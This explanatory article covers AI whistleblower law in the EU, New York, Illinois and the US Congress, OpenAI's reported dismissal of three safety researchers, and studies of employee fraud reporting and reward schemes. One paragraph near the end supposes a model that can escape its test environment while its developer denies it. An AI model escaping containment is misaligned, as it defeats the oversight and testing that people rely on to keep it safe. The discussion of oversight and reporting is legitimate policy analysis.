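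The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously in any official EU language, and staff can send follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. For example, staff could ask an anonymous engineer which test revealed a hazard, then request the test results from the developer. The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received or what they led to.

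The tool accepts reports from anywhere, but the directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco who used the tool probably couldn't rely on those laws to challenge a dismissal in California.

New York relies on its general whistleblower law, section 740 of the state's Labor Law. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. The law could therefore protect a worker who reports a hazard that might injure 40 people, although SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would exclude that hazard. It also covers former employees and many individual contractors. Workers must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

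*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as the exception among states, which mostly protect only reports of lawbreaking. Illinois is another exception, because since January 2025 its general whistleblower law has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Illinois law doesn't cover genuinely independent contractors.

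### The federal proposal

A bill in Congress would set a similar standard nationwide. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. The bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP). Twenty-two groups wrote to the HELP chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, but there is no sign that HELP has voted on the bill.

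In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. A broader draft bill, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December.

Grassley's bill would protect AI workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used similar wording for government employees for decades, and that courts haven't required the danger to be catastrophic. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration. The amendment to the defence bill covers contractors, so it would help all three people in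 the example above.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on AI safety and on making its models follow human intentions. The three accused the company of punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

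NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives each researcher's account:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni had helped to investigate the attack inside OpenAI. He said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property.
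- Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to her, she had received access for earlier work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI told NPR that all three researchers had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It shared an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a public statement in which the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

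The researchers had urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations. The two sides disagree about why the researchers lost their jobs, and outsiders cannot settle that without seeing the company's records. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome.

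In a similar dispute in January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in a case like this, which discourages remaining employees from raising concerns.

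### Does the law protect talking to METR?

The law probably doesn't protect Korbak's conversations with METR. Both SB 53 and California's general law protect reports to public authorities and to certain people inside the company, and METR is neither. OpenAI's agreement to give METR access doesn't change that. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, which might make his dismissal look unfair but doesn't make the conversations protected reports.

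The researchers could have a stronger claim if they had also raised concerns with their managers. Their work probably makes them covered employees. If one of them had reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI was violating SB 53, told a manager and was fired partly for doing so, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. The published accounts don't mention such a report or any particular hazard that OpenAI left out of a risk assessment.

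None of the three appears to have sued. That is little evidence about the strength of their case, because California allows two years to bring a wrongful discharge claim.

Legislators could close this gap by adding outside evaluators to the list of people employees may tell about an omitted risk. To protect trade secrets, they could include only evaluators who already have a confidentiality agreement with the developer. Evaluators can't question the omission of a hazard they don't know about, and employees who fear for their jobs will answer only the questions their managers have approved.

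### How often do employees expose corporate fraud?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, more than any other group outside management. Industry regulators and the media accounted for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission for 7%.

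Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to reveal fraud. People who expose fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. This is often possible in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study but only 14% of the others. Healthcare also differs in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

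The SEC introduced its own rewards for tips after the 2008 financial crisis. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the person who sent it can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. By September 2024 the programme had paid more than $2 billion to 444 people. It also attracts many tips that lead nowhere. In the year to September 2024 the SEC received 24,980 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. It paid awards to 47 people that year, mostly for earlier tips.

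Retaliation is common. Of the employee whistleblowers Dyck and colleagues could identify, 82% said their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. These were prominent cases, so the figure may be lower for ordinary complaints.

Fear of losing income also seems to keep people quiet. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos compared American states as they changed their unemployment benefits, and found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety when benefits became more generous. This study is more relevant to AI than the fraud studies because the complaints concerned physical hazards.

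### How far does fraud resemble an unassessed hazard?

Withholding a hazard can look a lot like fraud. If staff find that a model can escape its test environment and the company publishes a report denying it, an employee has a false statement to report to the authorities and test results that contradict it.

A hazard that nobody properly assessed is harder to report. The company may have broken no law, and the employee may have only a technical argument that colleagues reasonably reject. An accountant can usually show that a sale never happened, but a safety researcher may only be able to estimate a 5% chance of an accident. The research on fraud therefore supports protecting people who reveal concealed test results, but offers much less evidence on whether employees will reveal gaps in how a company searched for hazards.

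Rewards based on fines would also work badly under SB 53. The maximum penalty for a single violation, $1 million, wouldn't exceed the SEC's threshold for an award. Even without that threshold, the largest award for one violation would be

30% × $1 million = $300,000.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares when he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. SB 53 now bars contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but it doesn't generally ban agreements not to criticise a company publicly.

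A reward tied to fines would also pay nothing if an employee spoke up early enough for the developer to assess the hazard before breaking any law. Protecting that employee's income would work better. SB 53 already lets a judge intervene before trial, and legislators could add a right to full pay until the case ends.
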